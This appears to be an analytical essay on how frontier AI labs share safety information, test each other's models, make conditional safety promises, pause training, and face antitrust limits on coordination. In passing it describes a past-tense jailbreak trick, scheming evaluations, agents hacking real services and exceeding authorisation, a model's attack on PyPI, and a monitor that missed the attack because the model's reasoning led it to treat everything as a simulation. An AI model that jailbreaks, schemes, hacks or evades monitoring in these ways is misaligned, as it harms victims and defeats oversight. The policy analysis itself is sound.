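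In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and the Forum's later materials describe three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that somebody could exploit, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including information on who may be responsible and what methods they use.
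- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in making biological weapons, in hacking or in acting autonomously.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The full text of the agreement isn't public, and a commenter quoted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't tell whether or how the members would enforce it. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The report would be more convincing with some numbers, because one company could have supplied nearly everything while the other five read it.

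Jailbreaks are worth sharing because rival models often have the same weaknesses. When OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's in 2025, some models from each company could be jailbroken by a very simple trick, which was to put a forbidden question in the past tense and ask how people *used to* do something. A lab that learns of such a trick from a rival can try it on its own models right away.

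The Forum's channel seems to have played little part in the Hugging Face affair. Anthropic attributes its search to OpenAI's disclosure and doesn't mention a private warning. There was hardly time for one, since OpenAI went public a day after finding the evidence. A private channel would matter more for a fault that a lab can't yet fix or doesn't want to describe in public. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which is usually one-way, from a company to the authorities after something has gone wrong. The authorities won't necessarily pass such a report on to other labs. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

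Companies also share information about people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and biological misuse. Anthropic shared what it learned with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Both Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from such warnings, since a criminal banned by Anthropic can open an account with OpenAI the next day.

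### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the Forum involves a commercial threat as much as a safety one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on 6 April 2026 that they were working together against Chinese companies that copy their models by distillation, according to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. They share detection methods and information on customers who break their terms of service. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says that a distilled model achieves 80% to 90% of the original's performance for far less computing power.

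Sharing information helps labs detect when a company is collecting their models' answers to train its own. Suppose the company needs 30 million answers and collects 10 million each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through thousands of small accounts. Each lab sees only a third of the traffic and may take it for ordinary use. If the labs compare records, they may find the same payment details or the same odd questions at all three.

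Even so, this is rather weak evidence that the three companies trust each other. They all lose money to the same competitors, and sharing this information doesn't require any of them to admit a fault or give up a lead. A lab might share everything it knows about distillation and still not disclose that its own model had escaped its test environment.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies hoped to find blind spots in their own testing. They published the results together on 27 August.

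All six models were already on sale, and OpenAI used Claude through the same kind of API access that any business customer can buy. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but left in place whatever caution had been trained into the models themselves. OpenAI ran four main groups of tests on Claude and compared the results with those of its own models.

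| What OpenAI tested | How | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer over the user | Hide a password in the developer's instructions, then try to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
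| Not making up facts | Factual questions, with no access to the internet | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 answered far more but made more mistakes |
| Scheming | 13 invented scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models hardly differed overall |

In one of the scheming scenarios, a model has to promise its supervisor that it won't use a powerful tool, and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI counted how often each model did something it shouldn't, or lied about it afterwards. OpenAI warned against reading too much into the comparison, because it had designed most of these scenarios to catch its own smaller models misbehaving.

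Anthropic's half was less favorable to OpenAI. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found no seriously misaligned models from either company, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. These included requests for detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Models from both companies also showed sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when they were wrong, and Claude sometimes went along with a user's delusions.

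Both companies published findings that favored the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of what it measured. OpenAI's automated grader scored Claude below o3 on resisting jailbreaks, but its researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. OpenAI could have embarrassed a competitor by publishing only the scores. These findings are probably the best evidence that the two labs can treat each other fairly on safety.

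The exercise did little harm to either lab, however. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so it could say it had already improved on many of the faults. It also wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It valued some of Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as one on whistleblowing, because they checked its models in less conventional situations. VentureBeat presented the results partly as help for businesses choosing between models. A lab that expects its rival's findings to be used in sales pitches will be more careful about what it lets the rival test.

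OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, but the companies do not appear to have repeated it in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, is an example of the nearest equivalent. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic and one for Britain's AI Security Institute, but this was not an exchange in which each company tested the other's models. Embedded evaluators may have reduced the need for one. OpenAI thought in 2025 that independent testers would help standardize such tests.

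### When testing looks like copying

Soon after the tests, and before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* mentions only a dispute over terms of use, but WIRED reported both companies' reasons at the time. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and the company said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools in the run-up to GPT-5's launch. OpenAI answered that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to its models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

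Both companies had a point. OpenAI can't tell whether its safeguards have fallen behind Anthropic's unless it can try to break both. But an engineer who asks Claude for help with a dangerous chemical, to see whether it refuses, can use the same account to write code for GPT-5. Anthropic also can't easily tell an honest comparison from an attempt to learn how to beat Claude, because many of the questions would be the same.

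A lab can compromise by giving a rival's named safety team access for safety tests only, and logging what the team does. But if OpenAI's team tests Claude through an account that Anthropic monitors, Anthropic sees all of OpenAI's questions and could in principle train Claude to do well on them. So each side has to trust the other a little. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have managed this, since they published their results together a few weeks after the quarrel.

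### Why a lab would admit a fault to a rival

The simplest reason for Lab A to warn Lab B about a danger is that an accident at B would hurt A too. Suppose that admitting a fault would cost A $20 million in lost business, and that a disaster at B would cost A $500 million because governments would restrict everybody's models. A should tell B about the fault if the warning would lower the chance of a disaster by more than 4 percentage points. A has to think B is competent enough to act on the warning, but it doesn't have to like B or believe B's promises. If B is likely to tell A's customers, and admitting the fault would therefore cost A $100 million, the warning has to lower the chance of a disaster by more than 20 points, and A will probably keep quiet.

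Labs can keep that cost down by choosing what to share.

| What A could tell B | How it helps B's safety | How it helps B compete |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on A's model | B can try it on its own models | Very little, once A has fixed the problem |
| How A's agents got out of a test | B can look for the same opening | B can tell customers that A was careless |
| Large numbers of transcripts, with the model's full reasoning | B can study why the model misbehaved | B could train its own model on them |
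| The training tasks that taught a model to cheat | B can remove similar tasks | B sees how A trains its models |

The labs' recent choices mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI let METR describe the agents' message board at length, but allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from their reasoning and withheld some figures on the scale of the data. Anthropic released the whole transcript of Claude Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, which is useful to study but far too little to train a model on. It also admitted that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the attack, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Lab A's testers found a similar fault. Other labs that use one AI to monitor another can check for this immediately, and Anthropic gave away no training secrets.

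The commenter on the Forum suggests that lab managers might approve sharing more research if it went only to other labs, because it would be less likely to cause bad publicity. That is plausible, and sharing a dangerous jailbreak only with other labs is clearly right. But the public, governments and smaller developers would then know less about the models' faults than the companies that made the models. A lab could also tell its rivals about a minor fault and hide a worse one without anyone outside noticing.

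A lab that reports no incidents may not be safer than one that reports some. Anthropic ran some of its hacking tests for months before it noticed that Claude had broken into real companies, and it found out only because it looked. Another lab could report no such incidents because it had never searched its records. If customers and governments punish labs that disclose incidents, they will encourage other labs not to look for them.

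Sharing doesn't require much trust, since friends and enemies alike can read a public admission, but it is less clear whether sharing creates trust. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and reported the results fairly, yet Amodei said in 2026 that he couldn't trust the people at OpenAI. He does trust Hassabis, with whom he also swaps safety ideas. The exchange with OpenAI may have built some trust between the researchers who carried it out without changing Amodei's opinion of OpenAI's leaders.

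Letting a rival examine a model before its release, when a bad result could still delay it, would be a harder test of trust. If OpenAI examined an Anthropic model, for example, it would learn what Anthropic was about to launch and roughly how good it was. If the result was bad, Anthropic would have to decide whether to hold back a finished product on a competitor's advice.

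## Whether safety promises hold when a rival may get ahead

A lab that holds back a finished product gives its rivals time to overtake it. The labs have known this for years, and several wrote exceptions for this risk into their safety policies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their work, so we can examine what each gave up and what the other did next.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

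In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

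The promise has not required OpenAI to give anything up so far, and it may never apply. OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and after what Altman and Amodei have said about each other, it is hard to imagine either of them using the term for the other's company. The rival also has to be ahead. If three labs a few months apart each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI can reasonably think it might get there first, and so keep competing. The clause would therefore have the least effect in a close race, when labs are under the most pressure to cut corners.

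Altman (2026) left the Charter's pledge out of *Our principles*, a new statement of OpenAI's aims published in April. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and highlighted Altman's wish to keep power over AI out of the hands of a few. That wish may partly explain the omission, since a lab that helps one project win also helps concentrate power. But Altman did not explain what had happened to the pledge, even though he promised in the same document to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so a rival can't tell whether the pledge stands.

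### Exceptions for what rivals do

When OpenAI announced the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this exception.

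The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose Lab B releases a model without safeguards, creating a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a similar release by OpenAI would raise that to 11%. OpenAI could conclude that it was adding little. But if five labs followed B for the same reason, each adding one point, the chance would be 15%, and none of them would think it had done much harm. Staying more protective than B doesn't help much either if B has hardly any safeguards.

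OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions protect society only if the others take them too. On this wording, a rival could free Google DeepMind from its commitments just by not adopting similar protocols, even if it released nothing dangerous.

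Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as the strictest of the three because of its commitment to pause. In 2024 Anthropic added a footnote, much like OpenAI's later exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

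Anthropic published the change and gave its reasons, so it wasn't really being dishonest. But a rival that had planned around the original promise would have seen Anthropic alone decide to end it in less than two and a half years.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it refused to relax its terms for the US military. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei said the company could not in good conscience give them up. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

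Anthropic could lose all this and achieve very little, because the department could buy from somebody else. Google and OpenAI employees saw this problem, and in an open letter supporting Anthropic they asked their own leaders to put aside their differences and refuse the same two uses. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's limits. But on 27 February, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI had an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. xAI was also willing to supply the department.

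Altman did not think he had undercut Anthropic. He said the agreement contained the same two principles, that he had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that he opposed the label. But OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic rejected, and was relying largely on existing law and its own technical controls to enforce the limits. A few days later Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but said he had been trying to calm the dispute. OpenAI added more explicit language on domestic surveillance.

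Altman either got the department to accept protections as strong as the ones Anthropic had asked for, after Anthropic had failed, or took a rival's business by settling for weaker ones. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which was true, because OpenAI published only parts of the contract. In either case, Anthropic suffered for its refusal and OpenAI gained a customer, so the letter failed to keep the companies together. It may still have influenced the terms, since Altman had to defend them to employees who had publicly taken Anthropic's side.

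Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label. Anthropic also won much public sympathy, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Amodei could not have counted on either when he refused, so the episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. But the dispute was over how a customer would use a model, not whether Anthropic would delay building one.

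### The pauses of August to November 2026

Later in the year both companies held back their own work.

| Announced | What the lab held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold | To secure its research systems and extend its monitoring |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation |
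| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more persistent, but OpenAI was not satisfied with its unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

None of these decisions depended on a rival's promise. OpenAI paused in August for two reasons. The first was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The second, disclosed in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. OpenAI could have kept this finding private but published it the day after reaching it, which is some evidence that a written threshold can affect what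 a company does even when rivals are close.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring system alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training. By then, Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real companies, so it probably paused more because of these accidents than because of OpenAI's example.

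Altman seems to have hoped that rivals could join OpenAI in showing restraint. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he talked to staff in early September about a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected a shift towards safety to be costly but worthwhile, because it would maintain confidence in US companies. OpenAI paused training again later in September without waiting for other labs.

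Siddiqui also mentions that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of compute. A lab in that position loses less by pausing a training run, since it may be able to use some of the chips for paying customers. There is no sign that OpenAI paused for this reason, but a rival judging how much OpenAI had sacrificed would want to take the shortage into account.

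OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to Lab A's situation, because the model was nearly ready for release. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, points out that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a display of caution was useful. The news also came a day before Altman's speech at OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have helped the company too.

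OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer than planned. Releasing the earlier model would also have lost OpenAI some sales, since businesses don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. Holding it back was therefore partly ordinary quality control. Still, the delay shows that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a release while competitors were only months away, which gives a rival that doubted this some reason to reconsider.

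### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because Amodei says no incident, or credible worry about one, prompted it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

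Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect.

These figures are far apart because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and then train a better model in January than they would have trained in November. The AI Futures Project estimates that this makes up for about 94% of the delay. The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimate that if Anthropic kept this up for the whole period in which AI takes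 over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how long the danger would be delayed. Anthropic might lose several weeks of sales from its next model even though the delay is that short. A rival should judge Anthropic's sincerity by those lost sales, while the length of the delay is what matters to somebody worried about catastrophe.

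Anthropic's delay applied only to pretraining, so it could also have improved its models in other ways during the six weeks. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan himself warned, in answering OpenAI's proposal for common limits, that if labs capped pretraining alone, they would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of capability, because o1 gained its advantage after pretraining.

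A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was really pausing, or had finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its compute on the next stage as planned. Another replied that this would be an egregious deception after such a public statement, and that somebody would blow the whistle. A third thought Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would lose trust for very little gain, but might do so in the last few months before superintelligence. A rival most needs to rely on Anthropic then, when the gains from cheating are largest. METR's evaluators could probably tell whether the present delay is real, since they work inside the company and can see what its chips are doing.

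### How rivals answered the delay

OpenAI responded to Amodei's general argument more than to the delay. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

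They did not announce a new delay to match Anthropic's, but they pointed out that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is a reasonable reply. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, Anthropic may have been matching OpenAI, or at least declining to use the time OpenAI had lost. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic could wait without losing ground because its main rival had been waiting too. Nobody outside the companies can tell which motive mattered more, and Amodei may have had both in mind.

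Google and xAI do not appear to have announced delays of their own. It is too early to say that they ignored Anthropic or took advantage of it, because a training run started in early December wouldn't produce a finished model for months. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took staff through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

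### What restraint tells a rival

Restraint is evidence that a lab cares about safety only if a careless lab would not have done the same. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to a lab because it attracts recruits and pleases regulators. If a delay costs $200 million, even a lab that cares nothing for safety will delay, and its rivals learn little. If the delay costs $500 million, the careless lab will go ahead, but a lab that values the extra safety at $400 million will still delay, because the safety and the reputation together are worth $700 million to it. So rivals can learn much from a delay only if it costs the lab more than the lab gains in reputation.

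How much a safety decision reveals about a lab depends on what the lab expected to lose when it decided. By this standard, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms reveals the most, since the company risked a large part of its business with no assurance of sympathy or help from a court. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra reveals less, because releasing a badly behaved model would also have been expensive. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to judge, because nobody outside the company knows what it cost in sales, and the company also benefits from better security when its weights are worth stealing.

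A rival judging whether a lab keeps its promises also has to consider the unflattering cases. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often made sacrifices for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. OpenAI's record is also mixed, since it voluntarily paused its training in the same year that it took over Anthropic's Pentagon business.

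When a lab holds back a model, its rivals learn something they can't learn from a promise, but they learn only how it acted in the past. OpenAI held back a model in September when its test results were bad. Lab A wants to know whether Lab B would hold one back when B's results look fine, A's look bad, and a third lab is about to release. None of the decisions in 2026 put OpenAI or Anthropic in that position, so Lab A would still need some kind of promise.

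### Whether the promise should have conditions

Some safety frameworks include an exception that lets a lab drop its safeguards if a rival does. Critics reasonably object that this makes the lab's safety depend on the least careful company in the field. If every lab has such an exception, one reckless release could weaken safeguards everywhere, including at labs that would have preferred to keep them.

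The main defence of conditional promises is that an unconditional one may not be true. One of StanislavKrym's commenters illustrates Anthropic's reasoning with the guess that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% if another lab does. On those figures, stopping alone would make things worse. If the chance would rise to 90% if everyone stopped, which is another invented figure, Anthropic should want to stop only if the others do. Only a conditional promise would describe that preference accurately. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's own speed doesn't make the other labs more reckless, which is doubtful. Any lab can also convince itself that AI is more likely to turn out well if it develops it first.

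The fate of Anthropic's original commitment to pause supports this defence. Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it liked, so the commitment always depended on how the race was going, but rivals could see little of that dependence. Anthropic would have done better to write the real condition down in 2023. Rivals can at least see from OpenAI's exception what would release it from its commitments, and they should find out if this happens, because OpenAI must announce any adjustment.

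The effect of a conditional safety promise depends heavily on what a lab does before the condition is met. In June, Anthropic offered to pause if other developers verifiably did the same. If two labs make that offer and each waits for the other to go first, neither pauses. OpenAI's exception instead leaves safeguards in place until a rival behaves badly, so two labs with that rule could both keep their safeguards indefinitely.

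Labs could also abandon their safeguards by mistake. Suppose each of two labs has a 5% chance every three months of wrongly concluding that the other has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that neither makes this mistake in two years is only about 44%, and the first lab to weaken its safeguards gives the other a real reason to follow. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously would help, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the exception applied. The exception would be much safer if an outside evaluator had to agree that the rival had released such a model.

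Labs can also make a promise depend on something other than their rivals. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This has no exception for a competitor who keeps going, which makes it stronger than the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Pachocki's proposed limits would depend on something easier to observe. In the passage quoted by Davidmanheim, he expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and suggests that developers might need a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's reasoning before they pass the first limit. To resume under that rule, a lab would have to show that it could now monitor the next model, however nervous it had become about a rival, and the other labs could ask to see the evidence.

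## Whether competitors may agree on safety, and who sets the terms

Lab B's chief executive offered by phone to hold back a model if Lab A did the same. That call could result in both companies being taken to court, because American antitrust law treats a joint decision to keep products off the market much as it treats price-fixing. Even if the two labs trusted each other completely, they might still turn down the deal on their lawyers' advice.

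### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court could well call that a restriction on output.

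The labs would argue that they were acting for safety, but that defense might not help them even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so an industry couldn't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition in its own field was dangerous.

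Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the labs. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider that testing this in court would take years. A company that loses pays triple damages, customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

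Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that holds back on its own doesn't violate it, even if it hopes others will follow. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were unilateral in this sense, and so is the race to the top. Leading by example is therefore the safest strategy legally, as well as the one that needs the least trust.

In the two-lab game, the risk of a lawsuit lowers R, the payoff when both labs hold back by agreement. With the earlier assurance game's payoffs, Lab A should wait if it thinks B is at least 67% likely to wait. If legal risk takes half a point off R, A needs to be 80% sure. If it takes off more than one point, R falls below T and the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would prefer mutual restraint if there were no legal risk.

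### Warnings, tests and delays

Sharing a warning is the easiest case to defend under antitrust law. If Lab A tells Lab B about a jailbreak, neither sells any less and both can make their products safer, so A would probably win under the rule of reason. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at other labs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

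This uncertainty seems to have made labs somewhat more cautious. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Three of those members had announced in April that they were working together against distillation.

The article recommends a bill that its authors helped develop, so they have some reason to emphasise the legal obstacle. It acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A lab that doesn't want to share can use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is doing so.

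Sharing a common test is a little riskier. Suppose Labs A and B adopt the same test of whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent, and each decides for itself how to respond to the result. Courts usually judge common standards by the rule of reason, partly because such standards help buyers compare products. The antitrust risk grows if the labs use the test to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust suit.

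Slowing down together is the hardest case, and the legal risk depends on how the labs do it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger. There would be little legal risk if each lab decided for itself whether to pause. If each lab instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who ran the tests and triggered the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct promise between labs, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.

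The provisions that make a joint pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Each lab wants a firm commitment from the other, prompt notice of problems, inspections and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer would use every one of these to show that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

### Whether the labs need an exemption

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic differed on whether labs need government help to coordinate on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on the 12th that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver for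 this work and cited the airline industry as a precedent.

Both may be right, because Lehane was talking about safety matters in general, while Amodei's plan included limits on the speed of progress. Airlines can learn from each other's accidents without agreeing to fly less. Lehane's precedent therefore supports sharing warnings, and perhaps a common test, but offers little support for a joint delay. OpenAI also had a reason to sound confident, since asking for a waiver might have suggested that its talks with Anthropic and Google were legally doubtful.

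Google takes a third position. It supports an exemption, and in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) it mentions working together on standards and benchmarks as well as sharing threat information.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July, with two sponsors in the House. The sponsors' summary (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it mainly as a response to distillation, and mentions that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill goes well beyond copying. It covers six kinds of risk:

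- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, copying or developing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI that substantially helps somebody make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- AI that becomes much harder to oversee, contain or shut down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
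- weak security that could lead to one of these dangers or let one of those four countries in

Companies could share information about these risks and help each other reduce them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for its approval.

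| What the labs do | Legal risk today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A warns B about a jailbreak | Low, though lawyers may hesitate | Exempt, if B uses the warning only for security |
| Both use the same danger test and decide separately what to release | Usually low | Joint work on the test is exempt |
| Both let one auditor trigger pauses | Substantial | Exempt after notice |
| A and B promise each other to hold back a model | High | Exempt after notice |
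| Both refuse to deal with a lab that rejects the test | High | Boycotts stay illegal, according to the sponsors |

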